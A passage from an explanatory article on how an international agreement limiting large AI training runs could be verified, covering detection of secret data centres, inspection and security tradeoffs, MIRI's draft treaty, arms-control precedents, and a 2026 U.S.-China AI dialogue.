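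Electricity records could help narrow the search. A steady load of 10 megawatts is large enough for a power company to notice, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size. Foreign inspectors would also have to get the records from the country they suspected.

Builders, electricians, chip dealers and engineers would all know something about a secret AI project. A tip from one of them or a message intercepted by an intelligence agency seems at least as likely as a satellite image to expose it. The sensors and re-run jobs at declared data centres would not help, because they cover only chips that inspectors already know about.

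Breaking the cap in three days would not give the government a superintelligence. At the same speed, its 10,000 chips would need about four years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run. Other countries would have a much better chance of finding the site in that time. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, the same result would take less than five months. The time inspectors have therefore depends heavily on whether the limits on research are effective.

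### Inspection against secrecy

An inspector who can see everything in a data centre could also steal from it. A company would worry about its model weights and customers' data, and a government would worry about military secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the main political obstacle to some AI agreements.

To limit what inspectors learn, MIRI's draft would have them examine training code and data on site or through an approved secure system, and would bar them from taking storage devices away. Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. Governments might not sign without this exception, but a rival would most expect to find a secret project at those sites.

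The monitoring devices raise the same suspicion, since a network tap could contain a hidden transmitter or a way to sabotage the chips. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries approve a simple, public design and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. They also propose small "trusted clusters" to analyse sensitive data. The inspecting country would provide and guard the computers, while the inspected country would control the room and everything that left it. Inspectors might then learn whether a training run had followed the rules without learning anything else.

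Earlier arms-control agreements managed with less access. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years. Without going inside, they could weigh large vehicles leaving the factories and sometimes X-ray them. A power meter on the edge of a data centre is a similar compromise, though a training run is much harder to recognise from outside than a missile.

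MIRI's draft also has a political weakness, because a challenge inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council. The United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected country no right to refuse such an inspection, though no member has ever requested one. The MIRI draft partly makes up for the veto by barring countries from interfering with each other's satellites and other independent monitoring. A veto would also look suspicious, but inspectors still could not enter the site.

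### What the United States and China have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments took a small step in September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited President Trump in Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

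The U.S.-China agreement on AI does not limit what either country may build. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and neither mentions inspections. The Chinese statement refers to AI, while the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Negotiators who wanted to ban superintelligence would first have to agree on a narrower meaning for the word.

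The incident channel could still be useful, because officials who report accidents to each other may find it easier to discuss monitoring later. MIRI's staged plan for reaching its agreement starts with this kind of confidence-building, and the two countries would test ways to check chip use only in the third stage. Neither country is publicly known to have let the other try a monitoring device in one of its data centres.

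Amodo suggests the joint American and Soviet nuclear test measurements of 1988 as a model. An AI version could start with one data centre in each country, even without a ban in force. The two governments would have to choose a rule to test, such as a promise that certain chips only serve users and never train models. Amodo says engineers need this guidance now, because some of their tools can check only one rule.
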